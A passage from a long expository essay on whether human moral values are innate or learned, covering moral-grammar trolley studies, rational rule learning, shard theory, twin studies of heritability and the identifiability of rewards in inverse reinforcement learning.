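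A bolder version concerns particular principles. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, distinguish operative principles, which produce a person's judgments, from express principles, which the person gives as reasons when asked. In three experiments, 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 judged whether various actions were permissible. Their judgments were widely shared and did not depend on gender, but their reasons differed widely. Participants consistently failed to state the principles the researchers believed they were using, and small changes in wording could shift their intuitions in ways that seemed to puzzle them.

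Mikhail and colleagues argue that if people have no conscious access to some of their moral principles, one generation cannot explicitly teach those principles to the next. They propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty instead. This leaves out the possibility that children learn the principles from examples. People can learn skills they cannot describe, as when a cricketer learns to run to the right spot to catch a ball without being able to explain the calculation.

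### Four trolleys

The principle of double effect has received the most attention. It permits a harmful act if the harm is an unintended side effect, the good outweighs it, and no better option is available. Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, tested it on about 5,000 visitors to a website, most of them from English-speaking countries. In each story, a trolley will kill five people unless someone acts, and acting will kill one person. The figures below come only from the first dilemma each visitor saw, so earlier answers could not influence them.

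| Who can act | What they can do | The one death is | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turn the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing | a side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | a means | 11% |
| Ned | Send the trolley round a loop where a heavy man's body will slow it | a means | 55% |
| Oscar | Send it round a loop where a heavy object will slow it, with a man standing in front | a side effect | 72% |

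Denise's and Frank's cases differ in several ways, since Frank must also touch his victim and expose him to a new danger. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, and their cases are nearly identical except for whether the man's death is a means to saving the five.

Hauser and colleagues then asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. The researchers counted any real difference between the stories as a sufficient reason, even one that a philosopher might consider irrelevant. Only 30% gave a sufficient reason for Denise and Frank, and only 13% for Ned and Oscar. In a later study of about 300 people, 80% could explain why they judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission, but only 30% could explain why they judged intended harm worse than foreseen harm. These results are consistent with people using the principle of double effect without being able to state it.

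It is less clear how many people use it. If 55% permit Ned's action and 72% permit Oscar's, the share who permit Oscar's but not Ned's could be as low as 17%. It cannot exceed 45%, because only 45% object to Ned's action. So fewer than half of this sample can have drawn the distinction in the pair of cases designed to isolate it. At least 78% must distinguish between Denise and Frank, but they may do so for other reasons, such as the pushing in Frank's case.

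Phelan makes a related complaint in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, a review of Mikhail's 2011 book of the same name. In Mikhail's own data, 52% judged Ned's action impermissible and 62% judged Oscar's permissible. Mikhail treated each majority answer as the considered judgment his theory had to explain, so two fairly similar splits became opposite verdicts. Speakers of a language rarely disagree this much about whether a sentence is grammatical, and the poverty argument depends on learners reliably reaching the same answer. If half of them reach a different one, a theory of moral learning has to explain both answers.

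The leading nativists do not insist that double effect itself is innate. Dwyer calls such principles far too coarse-grained, and Hauser and colleagues suggest that the mind may use more abstract computations that nobody has yet imagined. They may be right, but this makes the argument harder to assess, because one must specify a principle before showing that a child's experience is too poor to teach it.

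### Open teaching and moral variety

In a commentary printed with the chapter by Hauser and colleagues, the philosopher Jesse Prinz emphasises how openly adults correct children's conduct. They scold, punish and withdraw affection, and they seldom hide their feelings when they mention something they condemn. He describes how a child with no moral faculty could learn a rule from this. When she does something her parents dislike, they get angry, and their anger makes her sad. After a while, just thinking about doing it again makes her feel bad, which Prinz counts as guilt. She also copies her parents' anger and directs it at others who do the same thing. On his account, she only needs to be able to classify actions, feel sad when punished and imitate others.

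Prinz applies this to the trolley cases by supposing people learn two rules, one against killing and a weaker one in favour of helping. Frank's push is a typical and vivid killing, so the first rule outweighs the second. Oscar kills only as a by-product, so the first rule has less force. To explain why fewer people approve of Oscar's action than of Denise's, Prinz notes that Oscar's story introduces the victim in a twenty-word sentence and Denise's in a ten-word one, so Oscar's victim gets more attention. He admits that these explanations are sketchy. They show that the judgments are compatible with learning, but he fitted them to results he already knew.

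Hauser and colleagues reply with evidence from six patients with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions. The patients judged many dilemmas as other people did, but were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several. Emotion seems to matter for some moral judgments but not others, which is hard to reconcile with Prinz's view that moral judgments consist of emotions.

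Moralities also vary more than a simple version of the grammar analogy would predict. Prinz's *Is Morality Innate?* argues that even the most plausible universal rule, against harming the innocent, has exceptions. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. On Chomsky's theory, languages differ because experience sets a limited number of switches in an innate grammar, but Prinz sees no such limit on whom a culture may allow its members to harm. A universal rule would not have to be innate either. Most cultures have fire and clothing because people everywhere face the same problems, and a rule against killing could be universal because a society whose members freely killed one another would not last.

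This evidence counts against an innate list of prohibitions, but it does not rule out a shared way of applying whatever prohibitions a culture has. People who disagree about whom they may harm could still agree that harming someone on purpose is worse than harming them as a side effect. Hauser and colleagues report preliminary support from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who judged versions of the Denise and Frank dilemmas with stampeding elephants in place of trolleys. The Hadza's answers resembled those of the website's visitors.

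Even a universal and innate pattern of judgment would not show that people have a faculty dedicated to morality. Ron Mallon, the chapter's other commentator, borrows an argument from Nichols that double effect may result from separate mental systems, one that weighs good outcomes against bad and another that responds to intentions. Hauser and colleagues accept that the mind represents actions, causes and intentions for many purposes besides morality. They claim only that some principles applied to those representations are specifically moral, and they could not say whether double effect was one of them.

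### Learning how far a rule reaches

Explicit teaching does not remove the problem entirely, because adults give children plenty of examples of wrongdoing but leave the limits of the rules unstated. Parents say "don't hit", for example, but seldom explain whether the rule also covers failing to stop someone else from hitting. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations in which young children rarely got explicit instruction in moral rules, and most of it was "no!" or "don't!"

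Nichols, in *Rational rules*, a book published in 2021, tries to explain how children work out those limits with general-purpose learning. Its central idea is the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could have done this, but the six-sided one is the best guess. It was about 460 times more likely than the ten-sided one to produce those rolls. Applied to a moral rule, the reasoning goes as follows:

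1. **Candidates.** The child considers a narrow version of the rule and a wide one. Whatever breaks the narrow version also breaks the wide one, but not the other way round.
2. **Evidence.** The child notices which events adults call violations.
3. **Comparison.** If all the examples fit the narrow version, the child favours it, because the wide version would probably have produced some examples of the other kind.
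4. **Expectation.** A child who has learned many narrow rules starts to expect new ones to be narrow as well.

Suppose a nursery has a rule about toys on the floor. The narrow version forbids children from putting toys there, and the wide version also forbids leaving them there. If the nursery has balls, dolls, cars and bricks, the narrow rule covers four types of event and the wide rule covers eight. A new child thinks the two versions are equally likely. The teacher then points out three violations, each by a child who put a toy on the floor.

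If the teacher chooses examples at random from everything that breaks the rule, each of these examples had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. All three together have a probability of 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/512 under the wide one, so the odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, even though nobody has told the child that it is all right to leave toys on the floor.

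Now suppose instead that a visitor picks three moments at random from the nursery's day and asks the teacher whether what is happening breaks the rule. In all three, a child is putting a toy on the floor, and the teacher says yes each time. The visitor was equally likely to pick those moments under either version of the rule, and the teacher would have given the same answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

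The child has the same three examples in both cases but makes different assumptions about how they were chosen. The assumption about sampling plays the role that nativists give to innate moral knowledge. It is general, since it would also help someone learn what a word means or which die a friend is rolling, but it has to be roughly true. A teacher who enforces the wide rule may notice a child putting a toy down three times as often as a child leaving one. Each example would then have a probability of 3/16 under the wide rule, and three of them would raise the odds to only 2.4 to 1. Parents mostly comment on what a child has just done in front of them, so their examples partly reflect what they notice. A learner who overlooked this would be too confident in narrow rules.

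Without an assumption like this, the three examples would be confounded, just as Anna's choices were when the kind option was always the polite one. The visitor's method has a different advantage, which is that the teacher's answer would have settled the matter at once if one of the moments had shown a child leaving a toy on the floor.

May explains how Nichols extends the size principle to double effect. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. A child who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the harm, while one who sets off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry only foresees it. If adults condemn only intended harms, the size principle favours a rule that covers only those. But adults also blame children for side effects, such as waking the baby by slamming a door. May notes that many everyday wrongs, including unpaid debts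 and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or foreseeable side effects. Nichols can answer that children learn wide rules where they see such examples, but then his explanation of double effect depends on how often adults blame children for each kind of harm. May mentions a corpus of recorded conversations in support of Nichols, but that evidence is about whether adults talk about what children do or what they allow, which is separate from the distinction between intended and foreseen harms.

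### Experiments with invented rules

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, set out to show that people could learn narrow rules from scant and ambiguous evidence. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper before its publication, describes the experiments. People saw examples in which someone broke an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They applied the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but they treated failing to prevent an outcome as a violation only when the examples had included such failures.

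After a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome, people concluded that the rule covered only acts. The size principle alone cannot easily explain this. In the nursery, one example would raise the odds to only 2 to 1, so a confident learner must have favoured the narrow rule from the start. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, acknowledge that people might have an innate bias towards such rules, but suggest that people have learned this bias as an overhypothesis, a belief about what the rules in a category tend to be like.

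The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955. Someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found that each contained a single colour can guess the colour of the next bag's marbles after seeing only one. Similarly, a child who has learned dozens of rules about what people do, and few about what they allow, could reasonably expect the next rule to be about what people do too.

We can quantify this simply by assuming that the learner starts as if they had already met one rule of each kind and adds each new rule to the count. After three rules about acts, the count is four to one, so the learner gives odds of 4 to 1 that the next rule will be narrow. One example from the nursery then doubles those odds to 8 to 1.

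| Rules learned earlier | Odds that a new rule is narrow | Odds after one example of putting a toy down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Three that forbid only acts | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Three that also forbid allowing the outcome | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |

A learner in the bottom row should still think the wide rule more likely after seeing an example that fits the narrow one. Ayars and Nichols tested predictions of this kind in three studies:

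- In the first, people learned either three rules that prohibited producing an outcome or three that also prohibited allowing it. Those in the second group were more likely to think that a further rule prohibited allowing its outcome.
- In the second, people who had learned three rules of the wider kind were more likely to expect another than people who had learned only one.
- In the third, people read about laws that punish deliberate acts or laws that punish even accidents, and then learned a new rule. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that the new rule covered accidents too.

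The studies show that experience can change the bias within a single session, but not that experience created it, because an innate bias could also change in response to evidence. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that people might have acquired the bias from experience. Their participants already had years of experience with real rules, whereas the theory is about children who have hardly any.

People also make systematic assumptions about actions that no rule mentions. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that people who had learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while people who had learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Both inferences make sense if the learner assumes that a teacher mentions the exceptions and leaves out the norm. But people were less willing to assume that an unmentioned action was allowed if it could cause harm. Adults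 have had many chances to learn this caution, but an innate aversion to harming others would also explain it.

### How well people fit the theory

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly, and included children. They told 480 adults about an island with two groups of cartoon creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore an item of clothing, such as a ribbon. The adults saw four ribbon wearers from the same group break an unstated rule, then judged whether other ribbon wearers were breaking it too. That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island's roughly 100 inhabitants.

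The size principle predicts that the smaller the group, the more readily people should conclude that the rule applies only to that group. If Glerks are a fifth of the islanders, each Glerk example is five times as likely under a rule that covers only Glerks as under one that covers every ribbon wearer. Four examples, all Glerks, therefore favour the narrow rule by about 5⁴, or 625, to 1. The table compares this calculation with the adults' judgments, leaving out the 12% of trials on which their answers fitted no clear rule.

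| Size of the group in the examples | Odds of a narrow rule, by the size principle | Trials on which adults applied the rule to that group alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 19% |

The adults' judgments changed in the expected direction, but by much less than the odds would predict. A learner who started with even odds and accepted odds of 625 to 1 would be almost certain of the narrow rule, yet adults chose it only slightly more than half the time. Partington and colleagues likewise found that people inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased statistical model predicted. They suggest people may have a prior in favour of inclusive rules. People may also have doubted that the examples were selected at random, which would reduce the odds even without such a prior.

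The results for 120 children are harder to reconcile with the theory. Children aged seven and eight took account of the size of the group, as adults did. Children aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everybody, however small the group in the examples. Partington and colleagues note that children have a subtle understanding of rules from as young as three. If the younger children were not yet using the size principle, it can hardly explain the distinctions they had already mastered. Nichols could still be right, because the experiment tested only whom a rule covers. Children might apply the principle earlier when working out whether a rule covers omissions or side effects.

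### What the learner must already have

Nativists reply that the theory doesn't explain where a child's moral concepts and candidate rules come from. To compare a rule against causing harm with a rule against allowing it, a child must already have the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong. The child must also be considering these two rules rather than some stranger pair, because the size principle can only choose between the candidates it is given. Kodner and colleagues made much the same criticism of models that learn grammar by choosing from a list that the modellers wrote.

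The reply succeeds against the view that children start with nothing. It gives less support to an innate *moral* grammar, because children also use most of these concepts outside morality. A child needs the idea of a cause to work a light switch and the idea of an intention to play hide-and-seek. The concept "wrong" is an exception, so the nativists' case is stronger there. Prinz would build the concept out of guilt and anger, but Nichols's learner needs some understanding of what breaking a rule means before it can learn anything from the first example.

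Nativists also object that the theory shows only how learning could happen. They claim that children are unlikely to learn moral rules from examples, given how they actually develop, though they accept that such learning is possible. Experiments on adults cannot refute this claim, because adults already have the abilities whose origin is in dispute. But the claim is about probability, and nativists have not supported it with counts of what children hear, the kind of evidence Pullum and Scholz demanded for claims about grammar.

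Their most serious objection is that Nichols has picked easy rules. Ordinary morality and law also include rules about self-defence, duress, provocation, the duty to rescue, and negligence, which means taking unreasonable risks. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message is negligent, but one who does so after an unforeseeable heart attack is not. To tell the two apart, a child has to compare what the driver did with what a careful driver would have done, and weigh the risk against the reason for taking it. A learner could use the size principle to decide whether a rule against causing injuries extends to accidental ones, but not to work out which accidents a careful person would have avoided. Double effect presents the same difficulty, because it requires that the good outweigh the harm and that no better alternative exist. Nichols's account covers the part about intention but not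 these comparisons.

The comparisons may not be innate. A child may learn what counts as careful driving over many years, from accidents and from hearing adults argue over who was to blame. The comparisons could also come from the purpose of a rule. *Learning social rules* objects that sticking closely to the examples makes sense when a rule is arbitrary, but that moral rules should not be arbitrary. Someone who learns that the nursery keeps toys off the floor so that nobody trips over them can see that leaving a toy there is as bad as putting it there. The purpose therefore favours the wide rule, even though the size principle favours the narrow one after three examples. But the child has to work out what the rule is for, and the examples fit more than one purpose, just as they fit more than one rule.

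May doubts that adults' moral views change the way Nichols describes. Many Americans became more accepting of gay people after learning that a friend or relative was gay, apparently because they could not reconcile their respect for that person with their general disapproval. No authority had given them new examples of violations. This kind of learning matters most if "values" means what people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from any rule that adults taught them.

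May also suggests that artificial intelligence could test Nichols's theory. If machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that would be some evidence against it. Success would be harder to interpret, because the designers might have supplied the concepts or chosen examples that made the limits of the rules obvious. A fair test would have to give the machine what parents actually say, including the many times they shout "don't!" and leave the child to work out what they mean.

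## Whether genes could specify human values

If children bring strong assumptions to moral learning, those assumptions must come from earlier learning or from their genes. In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), argued that genes could not supply most human values directly. Values concern things such as death, family or fairness, and a child learns what these are only after genes have laid down the brain's basic wiring. Turner's critics cite twin studies and the behaviour of newly hatched birds as evidence against his argument.

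### Wiring a feeling to a concept

Turner's main example is the fear of death. His argument runs as follows:

1. People learn the concept of death during their lives.
2. The neurons that come to represent it differ from brain to brain, because they depend on each person's experience and on connections that start out largely random.
3. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and then triggers fear.
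4. That circuit would need a connection to the right neurons, and the genes contain no address for them.

A programmer who wants to build an AI that values trees has the same difficulty. The network will probably learn what a tree is, but nobody can tell before training which parts of it will represent trees, so the programmer can't write code in advance that counts the trees the AI believes exist. Sensory signals are easier to use. Those from the retina enter the brain at predictable places, so genes could wire a crude detector of cute faces to them and make it trigger a reward.

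Turner draws the same conclusion about thinking of one's family, suspecting a swindle, and judging that someone has higher status. The argument would also count against some versions of an innate moral grammar, since a rule about intended harm must be connected to the concept of an intention. A nativist could answer that this concept is also innate and has its own location in the brain that genes can specify.

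Learned concepts might also end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, so genes could specify a circuit that connects to that place. Turner replies that the cortex develops very differently in people born blind, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept "person" would not find it there. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. By August 2022 he put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%.

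A related argument, that the genome is too small to specify human values, is weaker. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes of data, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Genes therefore cannot list the connections one by one. But a short program can produce a large and orderly result, so a small genome could still specify considerable structure. Turner's argument does not depend on size, because even a much larger genome could not specify where in the brain to find a concept that has not formed yet.

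### Values from simple rewards

Turner and another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope, proposed an alternative called shard theory. On their account, genes supply some crude rewards and a general ability to learn, and people learn their values from experience. The podcast AXRP (2023) describes the theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

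*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, illustrates the theory with friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers an innate reward, which is the only part of the process that genes have to specify in this example. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such episodes, the friend's presence is enough to prompt similar thoughts. This learned influence on decisions is a "shard", and a person's values are the collection of their shards.

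On this view, fear of death doesn't need its own gene. Death prevents people from getting almost everything else they want, so anyone who understands it will want to avoid it. One defender of the theory says they would also hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, which evolution never prepared anyone for. The same defender notes that children often have to learn that death is bad and that the dead are not just having a long sleep. This is weak evidence against an innate fear, because a child who thinks the dead are asleep does not yet have the concept of death that such a fear would depend on.

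The prior in shard theory is mostly domain-general. Only the rewards are specific to values, and they respond to simple events rather than to moral principles.

### Innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees that people learn their concepts from scratch but gives the innate part a larger role. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two systems. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, builds a person's understanding of the world. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the drives that genes specify, such as hunger and the aversion to pain. The difficulty is explaining how a learned thought, such as "someone just insulted me", can trigger an innate reaction.

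In Byrnes's example, a circuit in the brainstem responds to scuttling movement. It is a poor spider detector, since it responds to centipedes and misses spiders that sit still, but it makes the person tense and turns their attention to whatever is moving. Another part of the brain learns to predict the tension from what the person is thinking about. After some practice, a mention of a spider in the basement is enough to trigger the reaction. Genes can therefore produce a reaction to spiders without specifying the concept "spider", because the crude detector trains a predictor that learns to recognize it.

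Other people's feelings are harder to detect than a scuttling movement. Byrnes suggests that a face or voice activates an innate signal that another person is present, and briefly draws the observer's attention away from their own bodily sensations. Any feeling the observer then has in mind is probably one they associate with the other person, so predictors that learned from the observer's own pleasure and displeasure now respond to the other person's. A further innate setting marks that person as friend or enemy. A friend's pleasure feels good, which gives rise to compassion, and an enemy's pleasure feels bad, which gives rise to spite.

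The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with me is usually thinking about me, so I learn to seek out moments when other people feel good while thinking about me. In a follow-up, *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's effects into four rewards, which he calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation.

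Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but he describes the particular social circuits he proposes as speculative and "oversimplified at best". The animal evidence he mentions is inconclusive. For example, rats will free a trapped rat they are friendly with, but he notes that they might simply find a contented squeak rewarding.

If he is right, people have a prior that is specific to social life but contains no moral rules. That prior could still be fairly detailed. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* likewise suggests that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

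### What twin studies measure

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory is close to a blank slate view, and that behaviour genetics has refuted such views. Researchers have found genetic influences on moral, political and religious attitudes, and on much else that people care about. Miller also rejects Turner's reasoning, saying that genes can produce a trait without first locating it in finished form, since otherwise they could never have produced a spine.

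The comparison with a spine doesn't address Turner's point, because a spine, unlike a learned concept, develops in the same place in every embryo. The evidence on heritability needs a longer answer. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. As *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains, the standard method divides variation into genetic influences (A), non-genetic influences that make twins alike (C), and everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error (E).

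In the simplest version, identical twins correlate at A + C and fraternal twins at A/2 + C, so doubling the difference between the two correlations gives A, the heritability. If identical twins correlated at 0.60 and fraternal twins at 0.35, A would be 0.50, C would be 0.10 and E would be 0.40. The method assumes that the greater similarity of identical twins does not come from people treating them more alike.

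*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* collects the results of several studies that measured conservatism with questionnaires:

| Sample | Result |
|---|---|
| Australian twins | Identical twins correlate at 0.60 (men) and 0.64 (women) |
| Virginia twins and their relatives | Heritability of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women |
| Minnesota study of twins raised apart | Heritability of 0.56 |

*Political Attitude and Fertility* reports heritabilities from 0.30 to 0.64 for other measures of political attitudes in various cultures. These figures rule out upbringing alone as the explanation for political differences between people in one society, but they do not show that genes encode political views.

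A trait can have low heritability even when genes specify it in great detail. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers at birth, but accidents cause much of the variation among adults. Likewise, if everyone inherited exactly the same concern for their children, its heritability would be zero. Twin studies therefore provide the least evidence about the most widely shared values, which are the ones that proponents of a poverty argument most need to explain.

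A trait can also be highly heritable even if genes contain no information about it. Miller's list of heritable traits includes compulsive internet use, which no gene can have evolved to specify. Some people are presumably born more impulsive or more easily bored, and this affects how they use the internet.

Heritability estimates also depend on the population. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer criticises treating heritability as a fixed biological fact about a trait. Suppose genes and environments contribute equally to the variation in some attitude, so that its heritability is 0.50. If a government then made people's environments so similar that they contributed only a quarter as much variation, heritability would rise to 0.80 without any change in anyone's genes. For the same reason, a study of twins from one country cannot detect the influence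 of a culture they all share.

Miller's best evidence is that genetic influence on many traits grows with age. He expects a theory of simple innate rewards to predict that it fades as experience accumulates. In one study in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, which covered ages 9 to 75, identical twins were more alike in conservatism than fraternal twins only after the age of 20. Byrnes replies that his account predicts this increase. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing may never encounter such politics at home. As an adult, she will meet more people and ideas and is more likely to find the ones that suit her.

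Pope expected genes to explain about half the variation in people's values and did not think this conflicted with shard theory. The theory is about how genes influence values, while twin studies estimate the size of that influence.

### Imprinting and other crude cues

A more direct objection to Turner is that genes could pick out a learned concept using a rough description, without specifying where it is in the brain. One critic imagines genes that encode compressed versions of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, connect a reward to whichever neuron responds most strongly to the pictures. Nobody thinks this actually happens, but the descriptions would not have to be pictures. Death, for example, could be described as what follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. None of these clues defines death, but together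 they might be enough to select the right concept from those a person has learned.

Filial imprinting shows that a rough description can work. Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s with goslings that hatched in his care and followed him around. A young bird hatches without knowing what its mother looks like. It is drawn to something like a large moving object that stays nearby, and for a short period it learns to recognise whatever fits that description. Afterwards it follows that individual. This works because the large moving object in a nest is nearly always a parent. When people raise the birds themselves, the birds can imprint on a human, or even on a glider.

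Turner accepts this, but points out that a moving object reaches the bird through its eyes, and genes can specify where to find that input. He could not think of a similar cue that would reliably detect being cheated. His critics suggest that the cue for anger may be unreliable, which would explain why people get angry with objects. The birds' behaviour also fits two accounts of the cue: it might attach an innate response to the learned concept of the mother, or it might only supply a reward, which the bird learns to predict by forming the concept. Only the first account would mean that genes can target a learned concept.

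A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another of Byrnes's posts, points out that parents bond with a baby partly because of how babies look, but go on loving the child long after those features are gone. Whatever links the innate response to "my child" must therefore keep learning.

Other critics point out that animals had innate systems for regulating hunger, fear and mating long before they had a large cortex. As a cortex learns to predict the body's internal states, it will connect its concepts to these older systems, which may be why the thought of an armed stranger makes the heart race. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. Both sides think that people learn their concepts and that genes influence values through cues and rewards, but they disagree about how abstract a concept such cues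 can reliably pick out.

### Building a machine on either view

Pope expects that AI developers can guide a system's values indirectly, as genes guide a child's. If a short list of drives and a suitable upbringing produce human values, developers could copy both without having to write the values down. Byrnes calls this the "social-instinct" path in *Two paths forward* (revised January 2026). Developers would first work out how the human drives operate. They could then leave out the drives behind spite and the lust for power, if those turn out to be separable from the rest.

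Byrnes thinks upbringing alone would not give an AI human values. Some people who raised wolves or chimpanzees in loving homes have lost limbs when the animals attacked them. He also doubts that a good childhood would fix an AI's values permanently. Grown children often drop their parents' ways once they live elsewhere, and an AI that kept learning could do the same, so in the long run its innate rewards would matter more than its upbringing.

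Even with copied drives, such a machine would differ from any human. It would probably have no human body, and its makers might understand only part of the circuitry they were copying. It might also run a thousand times faster than a brain and get through twenty years of experience in a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with human carers would then take up most of its training time, so Byrnes suggests that it could learn mainly by watching videos of people. Each difference weakens the simplest argument for safety, that the machine will behave well because people with the same drives mostly do. Nobody yet understands how drives and experience combine to produce values, and developers would need to.

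If Miller is right, they would have to copy much more. He describes values as the product of thousands of genetic variants, each with a small effect, that influence the whole brain. Even if he is wrong, the twin studies show that ordinary genetic differences are enough to change people's politics, so a rough copy of the human drives might lead to values that no human has.

Miller also suggests that an AI could use a person's genome, or the known values of their relatives, as a prior for inferring what that person wants. This would be useful even if the machine had no human drives, but it would not make the machine care about what it inferred.

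Both views are theories about brains, in which innate rewards act on a particular kind of learner living among other people. Neither shows that a machine with a different architecture would learn human values from human data. A network that learns to predict text has no hunger and no innate response to a smile, so the same experiences might teach it something else. Its developers have one advantage over genes, since they can examine the network after training and search for its concept of death with as many examples as they like. Byrnes is cautious even about machines that resemble brains. He thinks the desire for approval does much to make people follow norms, but in the comments on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* he reports "strong concerns" that such a drive would not work in an advanced AI. He has no proof that it would fail.

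## Proofs of what a rational agent's behaviour reveals about its goals

The dispute over genes depends on facts about brains that nobody has established, but a narrower question about values has exact answers. Suppose an observer could watch an agent indefinitely, and already knew that it pursued a fixed goal by a known and sensible rule. Anything the observer still couldn't learn about the goal would be hidden for some reason other than a shortage of data. Computer scientists and economists have proved that a great deal stays hidden while the agent remains in one environment, and that watching it in a second environment can reveal almost all of what was hidden.

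### A model of choice over time

The proofs describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it from the following parts:

- a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, with probabilities for where it starts;
- a finite set of actions;
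- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state s′;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step the agent has to wait for it.

The agent's return is the sum of its discounted rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

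Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or switch, and both actions always work. The reward is 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A, and γ is 0.9. An agent that stays in B forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From A, it must spend one step without reward to get to B, so its best return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy is to switch in A and stay in B.

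The value of an action is the expected return from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. In room A, switching has a value of 9 and staying has a value of 8.1. In room B, staying has a value of 10 and leaving has a value of 9.1. The better action is worth 0.9 more in both rooms. The choice probabilities of a noisily rational, or Boltzmann, agent depend only on this gap and the agent's reliability, β. With β at 2.4, the agent would take the better action about 90% of the time in either room.

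### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning as a formal problem, saw from the start that it had too many solutions. For any observed policy, a large set of reward functions makes that policy optimal, which they call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The most extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because all policies earn the same reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", but they meet the definition of a solution.

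Ng and Russell worked out the whole set for rewards that depend only on the current state. The immediate reward is then the same whichever action the agent takes. Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observed action is therefore optimal exactly when the next states it leads to are at least as valuable, on average, as those from any other action. In the two rooms, this requires only that B's reward is no lower than A's. Rewards of 1 in B and 0 in A meet the condition, and so do 1,000 and 999, 0 and −5, or 0 and 0.

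Their remedy was to pick, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it is still a prior, since nothing guarantees that an agent's real goals are the ones that maximise this margin. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a later proof that the method is equivalent to assuming in advance that few things carry any reward. That assumption may suit a robot looking for a charging point, but it suits people badly because they care about many things at once.

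The zero reward is easier to rule out if the observer knows how the agent chooses between equally good actions. An agent to whom nothing mattered would presumably sometimes stay in A and sometimes leave. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal agent sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best, and under that assumption, consistently choosing one action rules out the zero reward. A Boltzmann agent with no goals would choose at random, so a strong preference for B is also evidence against the zero reward. Many other rewards are still consistent with the agent's behaviour under both assumptions.

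### Potential shaping

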